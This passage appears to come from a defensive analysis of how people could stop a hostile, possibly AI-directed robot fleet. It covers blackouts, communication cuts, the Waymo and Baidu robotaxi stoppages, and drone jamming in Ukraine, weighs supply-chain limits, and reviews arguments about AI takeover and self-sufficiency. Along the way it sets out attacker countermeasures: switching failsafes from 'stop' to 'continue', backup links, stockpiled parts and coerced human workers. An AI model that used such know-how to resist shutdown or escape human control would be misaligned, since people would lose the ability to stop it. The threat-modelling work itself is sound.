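People can prepare to hold out longer without power. In the Iberian blackout, more than 90% of customers of the Portuguese mobile operator DIGI lost all service within four hours, while the share at its competitor MEO peaked at just over 16%. Kehoe attributes MEO's result to larger and more widespread battery reserves. Fuel for hospitals, water in raised tanks that flows without pumps, and oxygen cylinders for patients at home would also help. So would keeping a list of people who depend on medical machines, as Castro-Delgado and colleagues recommend.

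Hand controls, by contrast, help because they need no electricity or software, so they would work both in a blackout and after an attacker had taken over a control system. A waterworks whose staff can open valves by hand needs power only for its pumps, and a shop that accepts cash can keep selling food. But staff have to know how to use such backups. During the Iberian blackout, some Spanish ambulance services had older radios that could have replaced the failing phone networks, but staff were often unfamiliar with them.

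Separate local grids could make shutting off the main grid much less harmful to people. *2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* reports that the Canary and Balearic Islands kept their power on 28 April, as did Gibraltar, which has no connection to the European grid. A hospital or waterworks with solar panels, batteries and suitable inverters could also keep running during a blackout. People could then leave the main grid off for weeks instead of hours, at least in places where food and medicine still arrived.

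The attacker could use the same stocks and equipment. Diesel that would keep a hospital open for three days could also charge robots, and robots could find electricity by looking for a local grid that stays on during a blackout. An ordinary European wall socket can supply about 3 kilowatts, enough to keep six humanoids working if they take turns charging. Defenders therefore have to guard any site they keep running, including its outdoor sockets and car chargers.

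## Cutting the communications that robots use

Cutting communications can stop robots while leaving people's electricity on, but it stops only the robots that need a link to keep working. A single robot may use several links at once, such as a mobile connection to its operator, a local wireless network and signals from navigation satellites. The effect of a cut depends on what each link carries and what the robot does without it.

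### What a robot loses with its link

| What the link carries | What the robot loses | What it can usually still do |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | New orders, or a remote operator's control | Finish a task it has already received |
| Positioning | Its location from satellites or local beacons | Navigate by cameras, laser scanners and stored maps, if it has them |
| Software updates | Corrections and new abilities | Everything it could do the day before |
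| Coordination | Other robots' positions and plans | Work alone, with more collisions and duplicated effort |
| Heavy computation | Large AI models in a data centre | Whatever its own computer can manage |

A data centre cannot control everything a robot does, however good the connection is. Light in a glass fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so a signal takes at least 20 milliseconds to reach a computer 2,000 km away and return. A humanoid that corrects its balance 500 times a second needs an answer every 2 milliseconds. Its onboard computer therefore has to keep it upright, while the data centre can make slower decisions, such as which room to search.

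Designers decide in advance what a robot does when its communications link fails. Some robots stop where they are if a regular "heartbeat" signal no longer arrives. Many camera drones fly back to where they took off. A delivery robot might finish its current trip, and a robot with enough onboard autonomy can continue its task without the link. In many robots this behaviour is a software setting, so an attacker who controls the software could change "stop" to "continue" before the attack. A robot's manual is therefore a good guide to what it will do only if the attacker has had no chance to alter the robot.

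Backup links also make a cut less reliable. If a robot has three independent links and people have a 90% chance of blocking each one, the chance that they block all three is 0.9³, or about 73%. People also need to time the cut carefully, because it could block their own remote stop command.

### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off power to about a third of San Francisco. Between noon and 11 p.m., just over 800 driverless taxis belonging to Waymo, a sister company of Google, entered the affected area. The Voice of San Francisco reports that they stopped 1,593 times, so some cars must have stopped more than once. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that the count covers stops of at least two minutes. The county's transport authority, SFCTA, gives a figure of more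 than 1,500 stalled driverless taxis, apparently because it counted stops as cars.

The cars could drive without working traffic lights. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but it sometimes sends a remote employee a request to confirm that the car may go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) claims that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and attributes the delays to a spike in these requests. The company has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Even if all of them had been on duty and helping only the cars in the blackout area, each would have had more than 11 cars to look after. Waymo's hotline for emergency services was overloaded too, and one city employee spent 53 minutes on hold.

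Overloaded remote staff explain most of the stops better than lost connections do. The blackout also knocked out mobile networks, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) presents the incident as an example of what happens when robotaxis lose contact with remote staff. Some cars may well have lost their connection, but Waymo was able to direct its fleet to pull over and park, so many of the links must have been working. Waymo has an interest in an account that does not blame its cars, but Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, also told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars.

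Waymo suspended service shortly after 7 p.m. and returned its fleet to the roads the next afternoon, according to Mission Local (2025). In the meantime, people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. SFCTA reports that stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters responding to two fires. Some robotaxis also blocked one another, and an article from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first. People who stop a hostile fleet by cutting its communications could face the same problem on the roads their repair crews need.

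Waymo can now send instructions to its whole fleet during a large blackout, so cars no longer have to ask for help at each dark signal. A weakness that a classifier records one month may be gone the next. Waymo introduced these confirmation checks out of caution, and an attacker who had taken over the fleet would have no reason to keep them. Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the government to require backup remote operations, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Backups would make accidents less likely to paralyse a fleet, but they would also make a hostile fleet harder to stop.

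### Baidu's cars in Wuhan

A loss of connection is the more likely explanation for a mass stoppage of robotaxis in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026. At about 8:57 p.m., police began to receive reports that cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, had stopped in the road (Zhang, 2026, *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption*). Police put the number at more than 100, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026), while 凤凰网 gives 80 to 100. Apollo Go had over 1,000 cars in the city, according to Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026), though the Los Angeles Times mentions only hundreds. Nobody has published how many were on the road that evening, so the share that stopped is unknown.

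Some cars halted in the fast lane of elevated roads with traffic passing on both sides. Other vehicles ran into a few of them, and the police reported no injuries. Passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to get out and waited inside nearly two hours.

The police blamed a "system malfunction" without explaining it. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that a recorded message in one car mentioned a "network issue". Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told the same reporter that a breakdown in communication between the cars and Baidu's central system was more likely than a fault in the driving software. In July, 凤凰网 reported that the cars had lost their connection to the cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk" procedure that made them stop where they were. These reports don't establish whether the network or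 Baidu's servers failed, but in either case the cars stopped because they lost a connection or service outside the car that they needed. Passengers also struggled to reach customer service, which delayed their rescue but did not cause the cars to stop.

Apollo Go suspended its Wuhan service on 1 April and was operating again in three districts by 3 August, 凤凰网 reports. The four-month gap is a poor guide to how long a cut would stop hostile robots, because Baidu spent the time making changes while the authorities investigated. An attacker would presumably send the cars out again as soon as the connection returned. How long the connection took to return in Wuhan is not public.

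The Chinese government's response may make cutting communications less effective. A draft national standard completed in June 2026 requires self-driving systems to cope on their own when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails. Such a car would be much safer in an ordinary outage because it could get itself out of traffic, but it may also be able to drive to a target without a communications link.

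### Jamming and satellite cuts in Ukraine

Robotaxi companies do not expect anyone to attack their links, but both armies in Ukraine jam each other's drones every day. The most common attack drones are small "first-person view" models, which pilots steer using live video from the drone's camera. In February 2025, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research body, estimated that 60% to 80% of these Ukrainian drones failed to reach their targets. Jamming was a major reason, along with technical faults, bad weather and pilots' mistakes.

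The drones remained useful despite these losses. Watling and Reynolds also estimated that small drones accounted for 60% to 70% of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed. If 70% of drones fail, an attacker needs an average of 3.3 drones (1 / 0.3) for each one that arrives, which is affordable when a drone costs a few hundred dollars and its target costs millions. Both estimates rely heavily on information from Ukrainian units, which have an interest in persuading foreign governments that drones work and that Ukraine needs more of them.

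Russia and Ukraine have both adapted to jamming. Some drones now unwind a thin glass fibre from a spool as they fly. The fibre carries the video and the pilot's commands, so there is no radio link to jam. Russian units used these drones very effectively against Ukrainian supply roads in the Kursk region in early 2025. The spool adds weight, the fibre can snag or break, and its length limits the drone's range, which was typically 10 to 20 km at that time. A human pilot still has to guide each drone.

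Other drones can steer themselves over the last part of the flight, once a pilot has chosen the target. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in March 2025 that this raised the success rate from 10–20% to around 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an attacker would need 1.3 drones per hit instead of about seven. The figures are based on information from Ukraine's military and drone industry, where companies have products to sell, rather than a controlled trial. Even if the true gain was half as large, jamming that used to defeat most of these drones would now defeat far fewer.

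Satellite navigation can also be jammed. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that, according to Ukrainian assessments, fewer than 10% of American satellite-guided Excalibur shells were hitting their targets after Russia learned to jam them. Long-range drones often use the same signals as these shells. The number of drones stopped by jamming is hard to measure, partly because Ukraine's air force usually counts them together with the drones it shot down.

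The armies also depend on Starlink, a satellite internet service run by the American company SpaceX, which Ukrainian units use to share drone video and control some ground robots. On 24 July 2025, a software failure took the service down worldwide for about two and a half hours. Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, said it failed along the entire front and that units flew missions without video feeds.

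In February 2026, SpaceX and the Ukrainian government deliberately cut off Russian units that had been using Starlink without permission, by allowing only registered terminals to connect in Ukraine. The news agency AFP calculated from maps by the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, that Ukraine then retook about 200 square kilometres in five days, its fastest advance since 2023. The institute thought Ukrainian troops were probably exploiting the disruption. It is sympathetic to Ukraine, and the advance may have had other causes, but Russian military bloggers also complained about losing Starlink. Russia's forces kept fighting by using other communication links, which suggests that cutting communications works best when people are ready to attack before the enemy adapts.

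### Shutting down the whole internet

Local cuts may not be enough if the robots take orders from an AI system with copies in many countries. In his RAND paper, Vermeer also examined whether the United States could shut down the global internet to stop such a system from spreading and coordinating its copies. He concluded that the network is too redundant and widely distributed to shut down reliably. It has few, if any, central points whose loss would disconnect everyone, and the companies that run it are spread across many countries. A highly capable AI might also find communication channels that ordinary users do not know how to use.

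Trying to shut down the internet would badly hamper people's own response. Finance, traffic control, public safety, military operations and the control systems of essential industries all use the internet, so a shutdown without preparation would do massive economic harm and could endanger lives. It would also only contain the AI, because copies would still be running on their computers. People would have to remove them by some other means and organise that work without the internet.

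Vermeer's conclusion covers only worldwide measures that the United States could take alone and at short notice. He is pessimistic about stopping an AI that has already spread around the world, so he emphasizes planning and prevention. Stopping a single robot fleet could require cutting off only a few sites.

An incomplete cut might still slow robots down by limiting how much data they can send. If 100,000 humanoids each sent 5 megabits of video per second to a data centre, they would need 500 gigabits per second in total. Sending each of them a short command every second, at perhaps 0.001 megabits per second, would take only 0.1 gigabits per second. A damaged network could therefore be too slow to carry the robots' video but still fast enough to send them orders to go to a particular street.

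Disconnecting a single country is easier if its government controls the few companies that carry traffic across the border. The Taliban government cut off almost all of Afghanistan for about two days in autumn 2025. *Deliberate Internet Shutdowns* (Schneier, 2025) explains that shutdowns interfere with healthcare, payments and education, and make it harder for people in war zones to find safe routes out. Some people get around shutdowns with satellite terminals, foreign SIM cards or mesh networks, in which nearby devices pass messages to one another, but most people have none of these. An attacker who had prepared for a shutdown could equip robots with the same tools, and might keep them connected while most of the population was cut off.

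### How the effect differs by type of robot

Cutting communications works best against robots run by a distant data centre or a remote operator, because people don't have to reach each machine to stop them. The estimate of P(stopped) can be high for these robots if the attacker has no second data centre or backup link. But a disconnected robot still has energy and working motors, so people have to disable it before someone restores the link.

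Cutting communications is less effective against a fleet that coordinates over its own local network, because the server could be in a vehicle. An electric van with a 75 kWh battery could power a 10 kW server for seven and a half hours while parked, and nearby robots could connect to it by short-range radio. To stop the coordination, people would have to find the van or jam the robots' radios, and jamming could also disrupt people's own radios. Even without coordination, armed robots in the open could keep attacking individually.

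Cutting communications has the least effect on robots that can operate autonomously using their own computers, and AI models that run on those computers are already quite capable. In February 2025, Figure presented Helix, a pair of models that run entirely on its humanoid robot. The larger model has 7 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and interprets speech and camera images. The smaller one controls the upper body 200 times a second. Figure claimed that the robot could pick up thousands of household objects it had never seen, and in January 2026 it showed a newer version unloading and reloading a dishwasher for four minutes without human help. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics On-Device, released in June 2025, also works without a network. According to the company, it can fold clothes, unzip bags and learn new tasks from 50 to 100 demonstrations.

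These are companies' own demonstrations of short tasks, mostly in tidy surroundings. They make it plausible that a disconnected robot could open a door, carry a load or follow a person, but they are not evidence that it could repair other robots or plan a campaign lasting weeks. Drones and driverless cars need less versatility to do harm, and a long-range drone can follow a route stored before launch.

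Robots may also soon depend less on a link for planning. A language model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 35 gigabytes at half a byte per parameter. Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a computer for robots that went on sale in August 2025, has 128 gigabytes of memory, so it could easily hold such a model. A model with a trillion parameters, the size of some of the largest that anyone can download, would need 500 gigabytes and would not fit. A disconnected robot would therefore lose access to the strongest models but could still carry a capable one. The whole computer would use up to 130 W while running it. If that came on top of the Figure 03's average of 460 W, the robot's battery would last just under four hours instead of five.

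## Stopping production, repair and replacement

Cutting production is the slowest of the four ways to shut the robots down. Working robots remain just as dangerous, and their numbers fall only as they break down or are destroyed without being replaced. Cutting production matters most in a long occupation, because every robot eventually breaks, however much energy it has and however well it can act without a communications link.

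### How fast a fleet shrinks

Suppose an attacker has 100,000 robots and loses 10% of them each month. If no new ones arrive, 90,000 remain after one month, 81,000 after two and about 28,000 after a year (100,000 × 0.9¹²).

If the attacker can still build 2,000 a month, about 43,000 remain after a year. The fleet goes on shrinking but levels off at 20,000, because 10% of 20,000 is 2,000, so the factories then replace exactly what the fleet loses:

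Long-run fleet = monthly production / monthly loss rate

The starting number does not affect this result. An attacker who began with a million robots would also end up with 20,000, but it would take longer. If people leave one such factory running, they will face a smaller fleet, but it will not disappear.

The loss rate makes a great difference:

| Monthly losses | Left after 3 months without production | Left after 12 months without production | Long-run fleet with 2,000 built a month |
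|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 94,000 | 78,000 | 100,000 |
| 10% | 73,000 | 28,000 | 20,000 |
| 30% | 34,000 | 1,400 | 6,700 |

Wear alone might disable 2% of the fleet a month, and at that rate a year without production would shrink the fleet by only about a fifth. Stopping production therefore works best when people are also destroying robots. Loss rates also depend on how the attacker uses the robots. Robots that guard a gate suffer less damage than robots that storm buildings, and an attacker who is short of replacements can keep most of the fleet out of danger.

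Stockpiles delay the decline. If the attacker has 50,000 more robots in storage, it can replace the 10,000 lost each month for five months. The fleet starts to shrink only after that, and 48,000 robots remain at the end of the year instead of 28,000.

A short attack may end before stopping production, repair and replacement makes a difference. In the first two weeks, the attacker loses about 5,000 of its 100,000 robots, and the factories would have replaced only about 1,000 of them, so cutting production leaves the fleet about 1% smaller. If the attacker can overthrow a government in a week, the classifier should give cutting production almost no weight in P(stopped).

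Stopping production, repair and replacement may do more to lower P(no recovery if not stopped). If 10% of the working robots failed each month and no new ones were produced, only about 180 of the original 100,000 would still work after five years. People who missed a one-year deadline for stopping the robots might still outlast them.

### Repair from dismantled robots

A humanoid has many parts that can fail. Tesla's Optimus has 28 actuators in its body joints and 50 more in its hands, according to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*. Suppose each body actuator has an independent 1% chance of failing in a given month, and one failure disables the robot. Each robot then has a 1 − 0.99²⁸, or about 25%, chance of being disabled that month. Without repairs, about a quarter of the working robots would stop each month even if nobody attacked them.

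If the attacker can swap parts between robots, the fleet shrinks by about 1% a month instead of 25%. A hundred robots have 2,800 body actuators, of which 28 fail in a month, and dismantling one robot supplies 28 replacements. This is the ideal case, since it assumes that failures are spread evenly across the joints and that nothing else breaks. Even so, an attacker with skilled technicians and no outside supplies could keep most of a fleet working for years.

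People should therefore try to deny the attacker technicians, tools and workshops as well as factories. They should also carry off any robots they disable, or smash the robots' joints, because the attacker can still take spare parts from a robot with an empty battery.

### Losses and output in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine gives some idea of how many machines an army can lose and replace. Ukraine's defence ministry claims that its forces destroyed or disabled more than 260,000 Russian drones between January and early August 2026, according to UK Defence Journal's *Ukraine says 260000 Russian drones neutralised this year* (2026). The July figures were 40,438 fixed-wing and 19,945 multirotor drones, or almost 2,000 a day. No independent body has verified these numbers, but at that pace a stock of 100,000 drones would run out in less than two months if nobody built more.

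Many of these drones would have made only one flight anyway, so their losses are a poor guide to how quickly people could reduce the number of humanoid robots. Ground robots are a closer match. Ukraine's General Staff claimed that Russia lost 12 of them on 14 August, which would be about 370 a month if losses continued at that rate. But no one can calculate a loss rate from that figure without knowing how many ground robots Russia had.

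Production can grow very fast when the machines are simple. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022, and more than 500 companies made 4.5 million first-person-view drones in 2025, 900 times as many. Ukraine used more than 200,000 a month in 2025, while its stated output averages 375,000 a month. The difference could be drones in storage or in transit, or one of the figures could be wrong. Units were still short of drones. OSW (2025), a Polish research institute, estimated that a brigade used several hundred first-person-view drones a month but needed about 2,500.

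Such an industry is hard to stop by attacking its workshops. If 500 companies shared the output equally, each would make 750 drones a month, and destroying ten companies' workshops would reduce the total by 2%. Cutting off the motors and electronics that all the companies buy may be easier, but this requires the suppliers to cooperate. The Institute for the Study of War credits Russia's allies, particularly China, with enabling Russia to produce jam-resistant drones on a large scale. An attacker with a friendly supplier could survive the loss of many factories at home.

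Humanoid production would be harder to increase as quickly as drone production. McKinsey estimates that the parts for one humanoid cost roughly $30,000 to $150,000, while a small attack drone costs a few hundred dollars and a volunteer can assemble one at a kitchen table.

### The parts that are hardest to replace

McKinsey estimates that actuators account for 40% to 60% of the cost of a humanoid robot's parts, and they depend on some of the least developed suppliers. An actuator usually combines a motor with a gear or screw that turns the motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. McKinsey advises companies on entering this market, so it has some interest in finding shortages they could fill.

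| Part | Main producers | Why new supply is slow | What an attacker might use instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Mostly Taiwan, with essential machines from the Netherlands | Very complex process, specialist staff | Chips from stores, cars and computers |
| Magnets for motors | China | Few plants or equipment makers elsewhere | Magnets from scrapped cars; heavier motors without rare earths |
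| Strain-wave gears (compact gears for joints) | Japan, with growing Chinese competition | Special tooling and long approval | Other gear types; gears from dismantled robots |
| Planetary roller screws (for strong straight movements) | A few specialists in Europe and Asia | Few suppliers, long delivery times | Ball screws, which carry less load |
| Force sensors | A few specialist companies | Slow, precise calibration | Robots with a poorer sense of touch |
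| Battery cells | China, South Korea and Japan | Dependence on Chinese graphite and equipment | Cells from electric cars |

McKinsey rates motors and battery cells as low-risk because car makers already buy them in huge numbers, and rates magnets, precision gears, roller screws and force sensors as high-risk. These ratings concern whether supply can keep up with a growing industry's demand. An attacker that has lost all its suppliers has to salvage parts, so those also used in cars are even easier to get than the ratings suggest. Strain-wave gears for humanoid joints are harder to find in cars, so they may be a better target for defenders than magnets, although magnets get far more political attention.

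Even a small attacker could also stockpile enough magnets. If a humanoid contains about 3 kg of them, which is only a rough guess, building 2,000 humanoids a month for a year would take 72 tonnes, and three lorries could carry that. A buyer who started early could store that much in a warehouse before anyone restricted sales.

### What export controls did to magnet supplies

China's recent export restrictions show how cutting supplies can disrupt production. In April 2025, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, and for magnets containing them. Exports fell sharply in April and May, and some car makers outside China slowed production or shut plants temporarily, according to the International Energy Agency's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*. The restrictions also affected humanoid robots. Elon Musk told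 investors that the motors in the arms of Tesla's Optimus needed these magnets and that the company was waiting for a licence, Fortune reports.

China eventually granted licences, and exports recovered over the following months. It announced much wider controls in October 2025 but suspended them a month later after talks with the United States. The suspension now runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). China has also suspended until 27 January a ban on exporting to the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which semiconductor makers use, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). But the licensing rules of April 2025 are still in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

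A refusal to export can evidently disrupt factories within about two months. Whether it would hurt the attacker depends on whether the attacker is inside or outside the exporting country. In 2024 China refined 91% of the world's magnet rare earths and made 94% of its sintered permanent magnets, the main type used in strong motors. If China's government helped the defenders, an attacking fleet based elsewhere could run short once it had used up its stocks, but if the attacker held China's factories, the shortage would hit everyone else.

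The defenders could not quickly build their own supply. The IEA expects existing and planned plants outside China to meet well below 20% of magnet demand outside China in 2035. It says that some of the machinery takes several years to obtain, and that producers outside China lack practical knowledge of making magnets to industrial standards. BOFIT's *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026) notes that refining outside China is growing but still small in scale.

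Manufacturers can also adapt to a cut in supply. After an earlier Chinese restriction in 2010, Japan's government and industry reduced the country's total demand for rare earths to 30% below the 2010 level. An attacker with good engineers could also redesign its robots, and might accept weaker arms or shorter working lives that customers would reject.

Stopping production would do people a lot of harm, but much more slowly than a blackout. The IEA estimates that full Chinese controls on rare earths would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk, and IEA figures for battery-grade graphite add over $300 billion. People can manage for a year without new cars but not for a week without water. But hospitals and power stations also need spare parts, so defenders would have to keep some factories open and check where their products went.

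### How far factories run without people

None of these restrictions would matter to an attacker with a self-sufficient machine economy, which would make its own magnets, gears and chips. Parts of a factory have long been able to run without people. By 2003, robots at a plant near Mount Fuji owned by Fanuc, a Japanese robot maker, worked unsupervised for up to a month and built around 50 other robots a day, according to VnExpress' *No lights, no workers*. That is about 1,500 a month, close to the 2,000 in the example above.

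But those robots did only one stage of the work. People elsewhere had to make the components and keep the electricity on, and someone had to return to the plant at the end of the month. More than twenty years later, Roland Berger's *Building autonomous factories to solve the labor scarcity challenge* still describes the "lights-out" factory, which runs with minimal human intervention, as "an aspiration rather than a universal reality". One of its best examples, an MTU line for jet-engine blades, can run by itself for up to 66 hours.

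The Chinese company Xiaomi claims 81% automation for a phone factory, according to SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone*. People still do some of the supervision and maintenance because robots cannot yet do it. Output averages one phone every 3.15 seconds, although the company advertised one per second. Xiaomi's car plant has over 700 robots and only a few workers in sight.

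The remaining human jobs are the ones that a fleet cut off from outside help would need most. A company can save a lot of money by automating 81% of a production line, but an attacker without people has to automate the rest as well. Suppose a robot's supply chain has 100 essential plants, each with a 99% chance of running for a month without human help. The chance that all 100 would run for the whole month is only 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰). Stocks between the plants would improve those odds, because one plant could stop for a while without halting the next. But a real chain, from mines to finished robots, has many more than 100 plants.

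### Whether an AI that killed everyone would destroy itself

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, compared losing a conflict with a very powerful AI to everyone on Earth falling over dead in the same second. *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, an essay by the research group AI Impacts, replies that both sides can lose a conflict. It argues that a transformative AI (TAI) would probably soon fail too if everyone suddenly died in a world like today's, because of this dependence on people.

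It argues that AI systems need electricity from a grid that people run and repair. Their processors last about five to seven years, and replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains in history, with a few key companies at each step in different parts of the world. Engineers learn many of the necessary skills through apprenticeship and experience rather than from textbooks, and other organisations have struggled to copy them. On this argument, an AI that killed these people would destroy the system that keeps it running.

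AI Impacts considers four objections:

- **The AI could work out how to do everything itself.** It might, but it could not be sure without trying. If it killed everyone first, it would be betting its future on skills it had never tested. Good robot hands would help, but most people have good hands and still find skilled trades hard to learn.
- **It could test the skills beforehand.** People would find this much easier to notice than a hidden goal. An AI that practised making chips or maintaining its own grid would be doing so in the open.
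- **It could enslave or persuade the people who have the skills.** It would then need the cooperation of all the relevant people, who are spread across the world. That seems harder than winning over a small group of its own choosing.
- **It might not care whether it survived.** An AI with long-term goals has to survive to pursue them. Without such goals, it would also have less reason to seize power and kill everyone. AI Impacts accepts that murder-suicide happens among people and that an AI might do something similar.

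A reader replying beneath the essay accepts that an AI would need people for more than zero days, but complains that the essayist didn't try to find out how many more. The reader argues that anyone who imagined being the AI and tried to solve these problems would have noticed obvious partial solutions. Readers on the web forum LessWrong suggested several. The AI might invent a simpler way to make processors, keep some people alive as workers, or inherit enough automated industry that it would have years to learn how to repair and expand what it had.

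An AI that could not replace its processors could combine partial solutions to operate for longer. Processors last about five to seven years, but they would not all fail at the same time. If they failed at a constant rate and lasted six years on average, 37% would still work after six years and 1% after about 28, so an AI that could manage with 1% of today's processors could keep running for decades. This estimate is optimistic for the AI because real chips wear out with age, but the AI could slow that wear by keeping spares switched off and running the other processors more gently.

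Electricity is the more urgent problem. Coal-fired power stations would stop within weeks as their fuel ran out, and probably sooner as faults accumulated. Solar panels can work for 25 years or more, though their inverters often need replacing after 10 to 15. An AI that had already equipped a few data centres with solar farms and competent repair robots could probably keep running for years after the grid failed.

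On balance, the essay gives a good reason to think that an AI which plans ahead would not kill everyone soon. It gives much less reason to think the same of an AI that plans badly. One LessWrong reader imagines a system that copies a fictional villain's behaviour, causes a disaster, and later calls for maintenance when nobody is left to answer. If such an AI has killed every human, the catastrophe is existential under the recovery test, even if the last computer stops a month later.

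### Estimates of how long self-sufficiency would take

*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, a LessWrong post, describes a scenario in which an AI takes over one country behind human puppets, has robots build more robots there, and only then attacks the rest of the world. The post says that the building phase "may take around 1 year" and that chip factories are the main difficulty. The one-year figure is a guess with no derivation given, but it is a useful starting point because it comes with a scenario. The post also says that the AI would be most vulnerable to attack from abroad during this phase, and that hiding the construction could be difficult.

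The post expects the robotic infrastructure to become comparable in size to the world economy. Suppose this takes a billion robots and the AI starts with 100,000. The number must then double 13.3 times, or about once every 27 days to finish within a year. A new chip factory usually takes at least two years to build and equip. The AI could capture existing factories, but even Taiwan's depend on machines and materials from other countries, which might stop deliveries. One year therefore seems plausible only if people had already automated most of industry before the takeover.

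*The industrial explosion* (2025), from the Oxford research group Forethought, estimates that a system of robot factories building more robot factories could double in size about once a year with today's physical technology. At that rate, growing from 100,000 robots to a billion would take more than 13 years. In the podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill also discuss the case for doubling every week and the limits that natural resources might set. Weekly doubling would take the fleet to a billion in about three months, but it belongs to a later stage with technology that does not exist yet.

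Forethought's figure of one doubling a year assumes that AI can already do all the necessary thinking and that robots can do all the physical work. It does not include the time needed to reach that point or any losses from attacks. Doubling in a year means net growth of about 6% a month. If people destroyed 10% of the machines each month, the system would instead shrink by about 4% a month and be about 40% smaller after a year. Defenders who could still reach the factories could therefore destroy the system gradually.

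A reader's reply to Forethought's essay proposes avoiding worldwide supply chains by growing biological robots, since fruit flies can double their mass every one to three days. Nobody has built anything like this, and the flies would need an enormous amount of food. The proposal is a reason not to treat a long estimate as certain, though it gives little support for a short one.

Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about when the first complete system will exist. Cotra works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and Lee is a journalist who has covered robots and driverless cars for years. Cotra's *Self-sufficient AI* (2026) proposed a milestone, an AI population that could survive and grow indefinitely without humans, and called it plausible within five to ten years. In her later debate with Lee, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she considers it more likely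 than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

Much of the disagreement between Cotra and Lee is about what is wrong with today's humanoids. Cotra suspects that software is their main weakness, and AI companies are improving it quickly. If she is right, the bodies that factories are already making could become useful very quickly. Lee thinks the bodies themselves are inadequate. He points to their crude hands and high repair costs, and gives the example of an elbow motor that wears out after a week, so the robot has to go back to the factory. He expects getting from a good prototype to hundreds of millions of cheap, repairable robots to take 10 to 20 years.

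Humanoid production could grow fast enough for Cotra's forecast to come true. If China's expected production of 100,000 humanoids in 2026 doubled every year, it would reach about 100 million a year in 2036. But wheeled delivery robots, which are simpler, had still not spread everywhere six years after Lee thought they were about to, even though they already worked well. He suspects that reliability, maintenance and thin profits held them back.

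They also disagree about unwritten knowledge. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra answers that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI systems on this knowledge, and that a sufficiently intelligent system could do the work badly at first and learn by trial and error. Her point about profit seems strong for chip factories but weaker for their thousands of obscure suppliers, where automation would save little money. She expects general-purpose robots to handle those jobs, so her forecast depends heavily on such robots working well.

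None of these numbers is precise enough to put straight into the formula. For a scenario set in 2027, it would be reasonable to treat a self-sufficient machine economy as very unlikely. For one set in 2040, the two positions are far apart, so the classifier should calculate P(existential) with both.

### Signs that self-sufficiency is near

AI Impacts expects people to notice an AI that practises running its own supply chain. They might see it and think nothing of it, because companies will carry out most of the practice themselves. Each will automate its own plant to save money, and no single step will look like preparation for an attack. Classifiers should therefore look at what machines can do without people, whatever the reason for teaching them:

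- Robots replace worn motors and gears in other robots for months, without a remote operator.
- A factory gets through its regular maintenance, as well as its production runs, with nobody on site.
- Chip plants maintain their output while employing far fewer maintenance engineers.
- A group of plants makes all its own replacement parts from raw materials in a trial lasting a year or more.
- A buyer without a clear commercial reason builds up several years' stock of gears, chips and magnets, or puts factories and power supplies underground.

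The hours of human work each robot needs are also worth tracking. If 100,000 robots each need five hours of human maintenance a month, the fleet needs about 3,100 full-time workers. At three minutes each, it would need about 30. The fleet would still depend on people, but an attacker could hold that many captive in one building.

### People who work for the machines

An attacker does not have to wait for robots that can do every job if people will do the rest. Cotra and Lee discuss workers who need no special training because they wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them what to do. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can replace people at a reasonable cost. Luisa Rodriguez's interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo describes a similar step, in which superintelligent AI coaches unskilled workers through construction jobs by phone. Human labour directed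 by AI also comes before autonomous factories in Davidson and MacAskill's account of an industrial explosion.

The number of human workers an attacker would need is very uncertain. Cotra asks whether a few thousand might be enough once millions of robots did most of the work. Lee thinks tens of millions is more realistic, because the remaining jobs are scattered. If a mine in Chile supplies something essential, someone has to be there to do whatever the robots can't. If one robot could guard 50 workers, controlling ten million workers by force would take 200,000 robots, ten times the long-run fleet in the example at the start of this section.

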